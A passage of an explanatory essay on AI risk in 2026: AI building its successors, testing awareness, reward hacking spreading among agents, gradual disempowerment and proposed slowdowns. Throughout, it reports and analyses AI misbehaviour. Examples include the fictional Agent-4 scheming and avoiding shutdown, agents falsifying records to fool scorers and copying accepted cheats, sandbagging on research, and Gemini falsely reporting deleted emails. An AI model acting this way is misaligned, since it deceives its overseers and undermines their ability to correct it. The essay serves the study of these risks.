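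METR's study is also probably too favourable to the companies because of how it was run. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR let them remove private information and avoided inviting comparisons between them. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusion. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but the public cannot learn from the study which company is the most careless.

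### AI that works on its own successors

Many researchers worry most about a model that does AI research. They argue that a developer will use its best model to build the next one, and hardly anyone outside the company will be able to see the result. The model will produce more work than the company's staff can check. If the model is flawed, the flaw can get into the next one through the code, training data or safety tests. That model then helps build another, and each generation is more capable and harder for people to understand.

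Four of the eight routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's Risk Report involve a model undermining safety research, leaving weaknesses in code for future models to use, or corrupting their training data. The company argues that customers' use of its models is less likely to lead to catastrophe than its own internal use.

*AI 2027* gives the clearest version of the argument, in a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. By spring 2027 OpenBrain's Agent-3 has fully automated coding, and people need several days to check one day of its work. Its training has taught it to do what looks good to OpenBrain instead of what is good, though it is not plotting against anyone. It is honest on well-defined technical questions, where researchers could check its answers during training, but elsewhere it tends to tell people what they want to hear.

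Its successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human by September 2027. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, so the copies do a year's work every week. Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and only a small part of it rewarded honesty. As a result, Agent-4 treats OpenBrain's rules much as a profit-seeking chief executive treats regulations. It aims to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it is willing to scheme against OpenBrain. Agent-3 helps to supervise it but cannot follow its reasoning, which is no longer in English. An AI in that position would have good reason to build a successor that shares its aims.

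This last step depends on Agent-4 having stable aims that hundreds of thousands of copies share. *AI 2027* acknowledges great uncertainty about what goals such systems would have. Real models have so far mostly misbehaved to score well on their immediate task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often got in one another's way, and when they reasoned in writing about falsifying records, they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. Still, some stopped working on their own tasks to help the group, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail. Agents can therefore end up working together towards a goal that nobody gave any of them, even without a long-term plan.

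A new model does not automatically inherit its predecessor's flaws. Developers can train it on different data, compare it with an older model they trust, and go back to the older model if they find sabotage. A hostile AI would have to corrupt the work in a way that survived all of these measures. But a model can also inherit a flaw when its predecessor is not hostile. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 tries to make Agent-4 follow OpenBrain's rules but fails, partly because it cannot tell success from failure any better than the staff can. Zvi criticises Anthropic for defining the danger too narrowly, as deliberate harm, when most of what went wrong at OpenAI was incidental and included damage to the training process.

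The point about secrecy is the easiest part of the argument to defend. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with the British government before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, so the government sees nothing. Real rules have a similar gap. Wiblin notes that AI transparency laws in California, New York and the European Union apply only once a model goes on sale, and The Next Web reports that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack. Companies have voluntarily given METR access, but they can still keep important evidence from the public, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's study of its pace.

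Keeping a model secret also means there is no evidence from public use. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR based its confidence that Opus 4.6 was safe partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident. On the other hand, a developer can watch a few thousand employees' agents much more closely than those of millions of customers, and can switch them all off at once.

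Staff are much more likely to notice a flaw if they can read the AI's reasoning. *AI 2027* says that if the first AI systems to automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, misbehaviour will be much easier to spot and the story will be more hopeful. In 2026 investigators could still read the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which is why so much is known about the agents' motives. Written reasoning may not remain this informative. Zvi notes that Anthropic admitted putting considerable pressure on its models' written reasoning by grading it during training, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader.

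### How far to trust a finding of low risk

Anthropic concluded in August that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed as a best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

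The reason for their agreement matters because if a model is safe only because it is not capable enough to be dangerous, a later model will be. Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, so such a finding goes out of date sooner. The Risk Report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's review came out more than three months later. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

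Testing is also becoming less informative because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaved well whenever it suspected this, only 40 of every 1,000 tests would show how it behaves when it doesn't. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in every 1,000 unsuspecting cases, testers would need about 3,000 such cases, and therefore about 75,000 tests.

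A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or changing what it does. According to Zvi, Anthropic argues that this kind of suspicion only partly undermines its tests. Zvi thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, especially if the model is dangerous. That seems right, since a harmless model has no reason to behave differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic lists among the limits of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

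### Handing alignment research to AI

If AI greatly speeds up the development of more capable models, people working at their old speed will struggle to keep those models safe. The obvious answer is to have AI do alignment research too, with thousands of copies looking for flaws in a new model and devising and testing fixes. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain follows a plan that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever published in 2023, when they led alignment research at OpenAI. Under this plan, a developer aligns its current model as well as it can with existing methods, checks whether this worked, and then uses the model to develop better methods for the next one.

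Using AI to reduce misbehaviour could work well where researchers can measure the result. For example, AI could try thousands of ways to lower the rate at which agents compromise computer systems in a standard test. But a low rate on one test does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, and the more a developer trains its models to pass a test, the less informative a pass becomes.

Mistakes in alignment research are harder to notice than mistakes in most other AI research. Researchers can see from test scores when a training method fails to make a model better at mathematics, but a method meant to make a model honest may improve its scores by making it better at appearing honest. Agent-3's rate of lying falls during training, but OpenBrain's researchers cannot tell whether the model has become more honest or has learned to lie more skilfully.

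More research does not help if the people judging it are easily misled. Suppose an alignment team produces 100 ideas, of which 10 are sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ideas and 20% of the others. They accept 27, and a third of those are sound. If AI produces 1,000 ideas of the same quality but presents them so well that reviewers accept half of the bad ones, they accept 540, of which only a sixth are sound. The team has ten times as many good ideas as before, but it is also relying on 450 bad ones. (These numbers are invented.)

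An AI's research can also fall short without the AI being hostile. Zvi agrees with Anthropic that staff would probably catch a model that deliberately did bad work, at least over time, but thinks they could easily miss one that put less effort into some kinds of problem. In alignment research, nobody knows how quickly a good researcher should make progress, so there is little to compare the model's progress with.

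Developers can use other AI systems as reviewers, but these are often copies or close relatives of the system they are checking and may make the same mistakes. As a partial remedy, Wiblin describes planting known examples of bad behaviour to see whether the reviewer reports them. In the story, OpenBrain also gives Agent-3 the same problem twice, with its memory wiped and a different explanation each time, and compares the answers. It deliberately creates misaligned models to test its methods, which fail on the worst of them. Those models behave well during training and tests and very differently afterwards. The checks on Agent-3 itself are inconclusive, so most of the people who know about Agent-3 assume that it isn't misaligned, and OpenBrain puts it to work on aligning the next model.

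## Misbehaviour after release, and which stage costs most

In July 2026 OpenAI took a misaligned internal model offline while it built new safeguards, according to Zvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. This was fairly easy because no customers were using the model. After release, more people can notice a fault, but the fault can also harm more of them. The model becomes harder to switch off as users come to rely on it.

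| Stage | Reach | Detection | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to customers | Every customer, within days | Good for common faults, because millions of people see the results | Good while the developer runs the model itself, but nobody can recall a downloaded or stolen copy |
| Dependence of firms and public services | Whole industries and the people they serve | Worse, because fewer people still know how to do the work | Slow and expensive once the old staff and systems have gone |
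| Control of infrastructure or weapons | Everyone who needs the power supply or lives within range | Immediate for a blackout, poor for a hidden weakness | Engineers can restart a grid, but nobody can undo deaths |
| Superintelligence | Potentially everyone | Poor if people cannot follow what the AI is doing | None if the AI can resist correction |

Some faults in released AI look like ordinary software failures. *AI 157 Burn the Boats* quotes a Financial Times report about an Amazon AI tool that disrupted a service after deciding to "delete and recreate the environment". People notice such a failure at once. A company that has only just adopted an AI can also go back to its old way of working within days, but ten years later it may have nobody left who remembers how.

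When AI controls infrastructure, people have much less time to notice a fault. OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face until six days after it ended (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*). The harm was limited, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) points out that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. An autonomous weapon might act within seconds, before its operator could tell a fault from a correct decision.

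Even if people quickly detect a superintelligence's misbehaviour, they may be unable to stop it. Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

### Millions of copies with the same flaw

Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes, whereas a thousand accountants would make different ones. This correlated failure weakens one of the main ways people protect themselves, which is to go elsewhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes how someone could be rejected by every organisation they apply to because all of them rely on the same model. Suppose each of five banks wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject a good applicant only once in 100,000 cases. If they all use one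 model and make identical mistakes, this will happen once in ten.

A society copes better when mistakes are spread out than when they happen all at once, even if the average number is the same. If one of a city's ten hospitals fails, the other nine can take its patients, but if all ten fail on the same night, no other hospital in the city can take them.

Buying models from several developers reduces the risk of shared failures less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make correlated errors, especially if they are large or come from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier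 Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies failed together more than two weak models from the same company. When the models received misleading information, the market's errors were five to seven times as large as with random noise alone. In the real Flash Crash of 2010, much simpler trading algorithms with similar rules briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion.

Correlated errors also make AI reviewers less effective. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model tends to overlook the same security weaknesses when it tests software as when it writes it.

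A developer can correct all identical copies of an AI system with a single update, whereas a profession has to retrain its members one by one. But somebody has to find the flaw first, and a bad update would reach every copy just as fast.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments (the design and predictions were fixed in advance) with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one wrong test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic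 check had usually labelled each piece "accepted" or "rejected".

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

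The network figures come from 12 networks in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% where they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour might have had other things in common, so the 44% and 2% figures do not prove by themselves that agents influenced each other. But in other experiments Vaid changed only the record, and the rate of cheating changed too.

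After an honest agent warned its team about a cheat, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted in the record. Vaid therefore suggests that systems should accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should reach a team before the code is accepted. Rejecting a cheat is not enough if other agents can still read it.

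The experiments do not show how often cheating spreads in real deployments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and the networks ran on a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The habit also faded easily. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated more often on their next problem (70% against 32%), but the difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes.

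The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their methods without anyone introducing the first cheat, so such cooperation can arise on its own. But this also happened in a test, not a real deployment.

### Harm without a rebellion

Gradual disempowerment is a loss of human control that needs no AI to rebel. Christiano described an early version in *What failure looks like*, in which AI gets better and better at delivering whatever people can measure and the world slowly drifts away from what they want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest argument:

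1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work.
2. AI replaces that work. Companies and states that insist on close human oversight lose to competitors that don't.
3. The systems then have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them.
4. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for instance when companies use their new wealth to influence laws.
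5. People end up unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

Kulveit and colleagues point to governments that depend on oil revenue, which need less from taxpayers and tend to listen to them less. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse an order, but automated forces might never refuse.

The process could look like success for a long time. Suppose people direct half of an economy's resources and AI systems direct the rest. If the human half grows by 5% a year and the AI half by 20%, after 20 years people are 2.7 times as rich as before but direct only 6% of the economy's resources.

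*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the capital even if they earned no wages, and that governments could tax AI systems' income. The leaders of a few countries and companies would have every reason to keep their own power, and if developers had solved alignment, these leaders would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them. The essay argues that a small group gaining extreme power is far more likely than everyone losing power. It also predicts that people, helped by AI, would respond as the harm appeared.

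In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects instead that scenarios of this kind include feedback that makes matters worse but none that restrains it, as if societies would slide into catastrophe without strikes, protests or political conflict, which is hard to believe given history.

Defenders of the argument reply that each proposed safeguard relies on another system that is weakening for the same reason. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* accepts that states can regulate economies and that culture can influence states, but adds that all three would depend less on people. For example, if a government supports citizens who no longer earn wages, it comes to depend on them less than they depend on it.

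The objection about ownership is good evidence against the claim that all humans would lose power, but it is little comfort to most people, because a few owners could keep everything. Jedlička's point is stronger, but a general strike works only while the economy needs workers, so people would have to start resisting while life still seemed to be improving.

### Whether wide use exposes faults early

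The main argument for releasing AI widely is that people find its faults while the faults are still small. A fault that occurs once in ten million tasks would appear about once every 100 days if a developer's staff gave the model 100,000 tasks a day, but ten times a day if customers gave it 100 million. Users do find and report many faults. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected incidents from public reports, including one in which an AI invented the results of trading tests it had never run. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted 6,623 failures that users described online.

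Only 127 of those failures, or 1.9%, were cases where an agent appeared to succeed without achieving what the user wanted. This is weak evidence of how common such cases are, because people can only report the ones they notice. Wide use therefore exposes obvious faults more reliably than faults that look like success. It may also miss a fault that appears only in a crisis, when every copy could fail at once.

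The argument also depends on models improving slowly enough for developers to use complaints about one model to fix the next. If models improve very fast, customers may still be finding faults in a model several generations behind the one whose faults matter most.

### One flaw, from training to the power grid

Today's models already hide poor results to appear successful. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. They are not yet very determined to hide these failures. In the discussion of the essay, one reader agreed that they generally admit a mistake when asked directly.

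During training, a model earns a reward for any false report the checker misses. Christiano warns that penalties sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly rather than to stop. Still, the loss at this stage is mostly time and computing power.

In AI research, the same model might report poor results for a new safety method as a success. This does no immediate harm, but researchers may use the method to train the next model, which then helps to judge the one after that. By the time anyone suspects the original result, they may have to recheck everything that relied on it, using AI systems that the method helped to produce.

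A customer is more likely to find out. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clear out an email account. It ran out of permitted requests and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible email. The owner of a real account would only have to open it to see that the emails were still there. A false claim in a long financial analysis is harder to spot, and the customer may act on it before noticing the error.

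In critical infrastructure, a false report can hide a danger until something breaks. *DecepEval* (2026) put agents under pressure to report success in cybersecurity, coding and aviation-safety tasks, and found more deception in all three. Often the agent recognised the truth but overstated what it had completed. These were simulations, but an AI that wrongly recorded a safety inspection as complete would mislead a real operator in the same way. If many power companies used that model, they could all have the same hidden weakness, and a single storm could expose it at all of them.

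### Which stage costs most

The mistake and the harm may come at different stages. In the worse of *AI 2027*'s two endings, as Lifland described it to AXRP, the decisive mistake happens inside a single company in 2027, when misaligned AI systems pass on their own goals to their successors. Companies and governments then deploy the AI systems everywhere because they are so capable. By 2030 people formally approve decisions but have little real power, and the AI systems kill nearly everyone.

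People who expect AI progress to compound quickly tend to worry most about AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* expects companies to release few models in the middle of an intelligence explosion, because they would rather use the computing power to go faster. Customers would then have little chance to find the flaws, and safety would depend on a few people inside the company. Christiano thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He warns, in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, that humanity might struggle to recover from an incident like the Hugging Face attack if the model were as advanced as a future "GPT-10". Zvi suspects that many people doubt this. If each generation of AI speeds up the next only a little, staff have time to check the work, and much of the extra danger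 of AI research disappears.

Broad dependence is the greater worry if progress is gradual and no developer gets far ahead. Kulveit and colleagues take this view, as does Stephen Casper, an incoming professor at Harvard. In Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Casper is relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence but fears that a few companies will enfeeble the public. This view assumes that institutions will stop needing people and that people won't resist while they still can.

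A third answer is that misbehaviour does the most harm at the last stage where humans can still correct the system, because whatever they miss then becomes permanent. The end of that stage may have no obvious date, since Zvi expects people to lose gradually the ability to change course. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano explained how this could happen without an attack. Once people have delegated nearly all work to AI, almost everyone acting in the world is an AI that does not want the change reversed, and "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes".

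An invented example shows how much this last assumption matters. Suppose 1,000 serious flaws arise in training, and at each stage people catch a share of those that remain: 90% in training, 50% in AI research, 80% in customer use and 50% in infrastructure.

| Stage | Flaws present | Flaws caught | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| AI research | 100 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
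| Customer use | 50 | 40 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Infrastructure | 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Too late to correct | 5 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

Nearly all the cost comes from the five flaws that nobody catches in time. If superintelligence arrives before release, customers and infrastructure operators have no chance to catch flaws, and 50 become permanent instead of five. AI research is then the last stage when people can correct flaws. If progress is slow, the last chance comes much later, when firms and governments already depend on AI. The third answer is therefore the same as one of the other two, depending on the pace of progress.

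In the example, halving the number of flaws missed at any one stage also halves the number that become permanent, provided the later checks still happen. When nobody knows how fast progress will be, this suggests putting the effort into better checks during training and AI research, which help at any pace, because better checks after release help only if there is time to use them. None of these checks would prevent gradual disempowerment, which can happen even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks.

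## How a deliberate slowdown would change the timetable

AI Futures Project expects an SAR in 2027 only if nobody deliberately slows development. Zvi accepts that timelines would lengthen if companies or governments acted together to limit progress. How much they would lengthen depends on what people restrict:

| Measure | What takes longer | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training | Building the next model | Smaller experiments, chip purchases, use of existing models |
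| Cap on capability | Getting past a set level of ability | Everything below that level |
| Restricted internal use | Putting a new model to work on its successor | Research with older models |
| Slower release | Getting the model to customers | Research inside the company |

Releasing models more slowly barely delays superintelligence, because a developer can use its best model for research before releasing it. The other three measures can slow the research itself.

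### Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

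Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. The models of the time could not deceive or act on their own to any serious extent, so researchers could have learned little about alignment from studying them. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's follow-up of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that regulators could also block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He does not say where the thresholds should be.

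Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version of the wait. It is meant to work like a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The company has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

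A waiting period delays the next model by less than its own length, because staff can carry on with the older model. If the new model would make research *g* times as fast as the old one, and the next model takes longer to build than the wait lasts, then

delay = length of wait × (1 − 1/*g*)

| Wait | Delay if *g* is 1.25 | Delay if *g* is 1.5 | Delay if *g* is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 5 days | 7 days |
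| 60 days | 12 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 30 days | 45 days |

If an SAR is three generations away and would otherwise arrive in September 2027, a 90-day wait in each generation delays it to December, assuming a *g* of 1.5. That delay is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts, but the wait has more effect as AI becomes more useful. Even if a company could build a new model every week, the AI doing its research would still be at least 60 or 90 days old, so the feedback loop could not accelerate out of control within days.

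The rule covers only models that are much more capable than their predecessors, so a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The first test would be whether people can still monitor the AI.

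The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, with lower values meaning better predictions. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Their geometric mean is 25%. Perplexity is 1 divided by this mean, or 4, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Researchers usually quote its natural logarithm, here 1.39, which they also call the pretraining loss.

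OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November. They measure how well its models predict code from OpenAI's own codebase. The first column comes from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, and the others follow from it:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
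|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The differences look small but compound with every token. Over 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about three million times as high as GPT-4 does.

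*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace but takes less than five months at the new one, so OpenAI would soon reach a limit set at 0.70. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi mentions a suspicion that the steep fall is partly a measurement error, but doubts it.

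It is unknown how long such a limit would delay AI. Pachocki would keep it until researchers reach a milestone, such as finding a successor to the tools that monitor AI's written reasoning. But his proposal does not specify the milestone or who would verify it, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out. The limit causes no delay if researchers reach the milestone before AI reaches the limit, but becomes a permanent cap if they never reach it.

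Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data but thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's examples from OpenAI's own models:

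| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that people would game the measure once it became a target. For example, a company could train a model on text unlike the test material, so that it predicted the test text poorly but still did its job well. A limit on pretraining could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to cheat when the scoring is flawed.

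Pachocki had already listed several weaknesses, including that developers use different test data, and he wanted other measurements alongside perplexity. The two companies are therefore closer than the exchange suggests. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan would combine benchmark scores with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors and a delay before internal use. This combination would be harder to game, but it would be difficult to turn into one number that rivals could agree on.

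Limits on training compute would be simpler still, but Kaplan's post suggests that they would miss a lot. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is only about five times GPT-4's estimated training compute.

### A full pause, and who opposes one

Lifland and colleagues want to go further than either company. Ideally, they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and they point to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan. They think companies are not on track to align an SAR, and that letting a misaligned one build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. In Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have proposed banning superintelligence permanently, according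 to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Nvidia's Jensen Huang does not think the industry needs to slow down, and President Trump was sceptical of Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that Nvidia would lose orders if companies built fewer models. AI developers have a financial interest in a slowdown, because it would spare them some of the rising cost of each new model. An agreement between rivals to slow down could break competition law, which is one reason the companies need governments to act.

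The most common objection to a slowdown concerns China. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, measured by release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers could not train on American models' outputs, buy the same data later at a lower price, or pick up American developers' ideas.

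If the United States slows down, China has less American progress to follow. Suppose American companies start with a seven-month lead and work at half speed for a year. If China continues at full speed, the lead shrinks to one month. If half of China's progress (an invented figure) depends on following the United States, China slows to three-quarters of its old speed and the lead shrinks only to four months. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it, and that slower release might not shrink it at all.

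Amodei would slow down only by as much as the American lead allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, so the right moment to slow down might never come. Lifland and colleagues add that China could probably steal the method for training an SAR, and perhaps the model itself. If they are right, American companies would gain little by racing to build one before they can protect it.

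Verifying a slowdown would be difficult even if China were not involved. A very large training run is fairly hard to hide because it needs many chips in one place, but checking that a company is not using its newest model for research requires seeing what its staff and AI agents do every day. Evaluators with an employee's access could do this at Anthropic, but no equivalent arrangement exists in China. Amodei himself is sceptical about global coordination, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026).

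### The unused-compute objection

During a pause in training, companies can still buy chips and improve algorithms. When the pause ends, they can use all the new chips and better algorithms at once.

Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so effective compute normally grows ninefold. Companies then stop training frontier models for a year. What they have when they resume depends on what continued in the meantime:

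| What continued during the pause | Effective compute afterwards | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and algorithmic research at full speed | 9 times | None |
| Chip purchases at full speed, algorithmic research at half speed | 5.2 times | 3 months |
| Chip purchases only | 3 times | 6 months |
| Neither | No change | 12 months |

In the first row, the pause delays only milestones that would have fallen within that year. It also does some harm, because a company that would have trained three models, each with about twice the effective compute of the last, instead makes the whole ninefold jump in one step, and its staff never see the two models in between. If the new model can do AI research, it also starts with three times as many chips to run copies of itself.

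The scenario in the first row is unlikely, though. Researchers need large training runs to find out which ideas work at scale, and Anthropic expects smaller experiments to make up for only part of its delay. Investors may also buy fewer chips if companies have no new models to sell. The more AI research relies on the latest AI to speed it up, the more a pause slows algorithmic progress too.

Companies can also avoid the sudden jump by training the intermediate models after the pause and testing each one before training the next. In the example, those two runs would use about 70% as much compute as the final one, which is a lot, but manageable for a company that has just saved a year's worth. Successive limits like those OpenAI proposes would also prevent the jump. The objection is therefore a good argument against a short pause with no plan for how it ends, but a much weaker one against slowing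 down step by step.

### What governments have agreed

No government has yet legally required a company to slow down. On 29 September six technology executives, including Amodei and Huang, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or test.

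The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. It also reports that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

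Britain wants countries to sign a proposed "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office said on 30 November that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these measures limits how fast AI may improve, so a country could support them all without delaying any model.

### Where a month of delay buys most

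Safety researchers can do more with an extra month at some stages of development than at others. Before training, they can make the model harder to steal and fix training tasks that reward cheating, but they have no new model to study. Just before release, they can still protect customers, but the model may already have spent weeks helping to build its successor.

The best time for a month's delay is probably after training and before the model does any AI research. Researchers can then examine the system they are worried about, and nothing yet depends on its work. They could plant known faults to see whether the monitors catch them, check whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, and let outside evaluators read its transcripts. They would also have to decide beforehand which results would extend the delay, because otherwise it may not change what the company does next.

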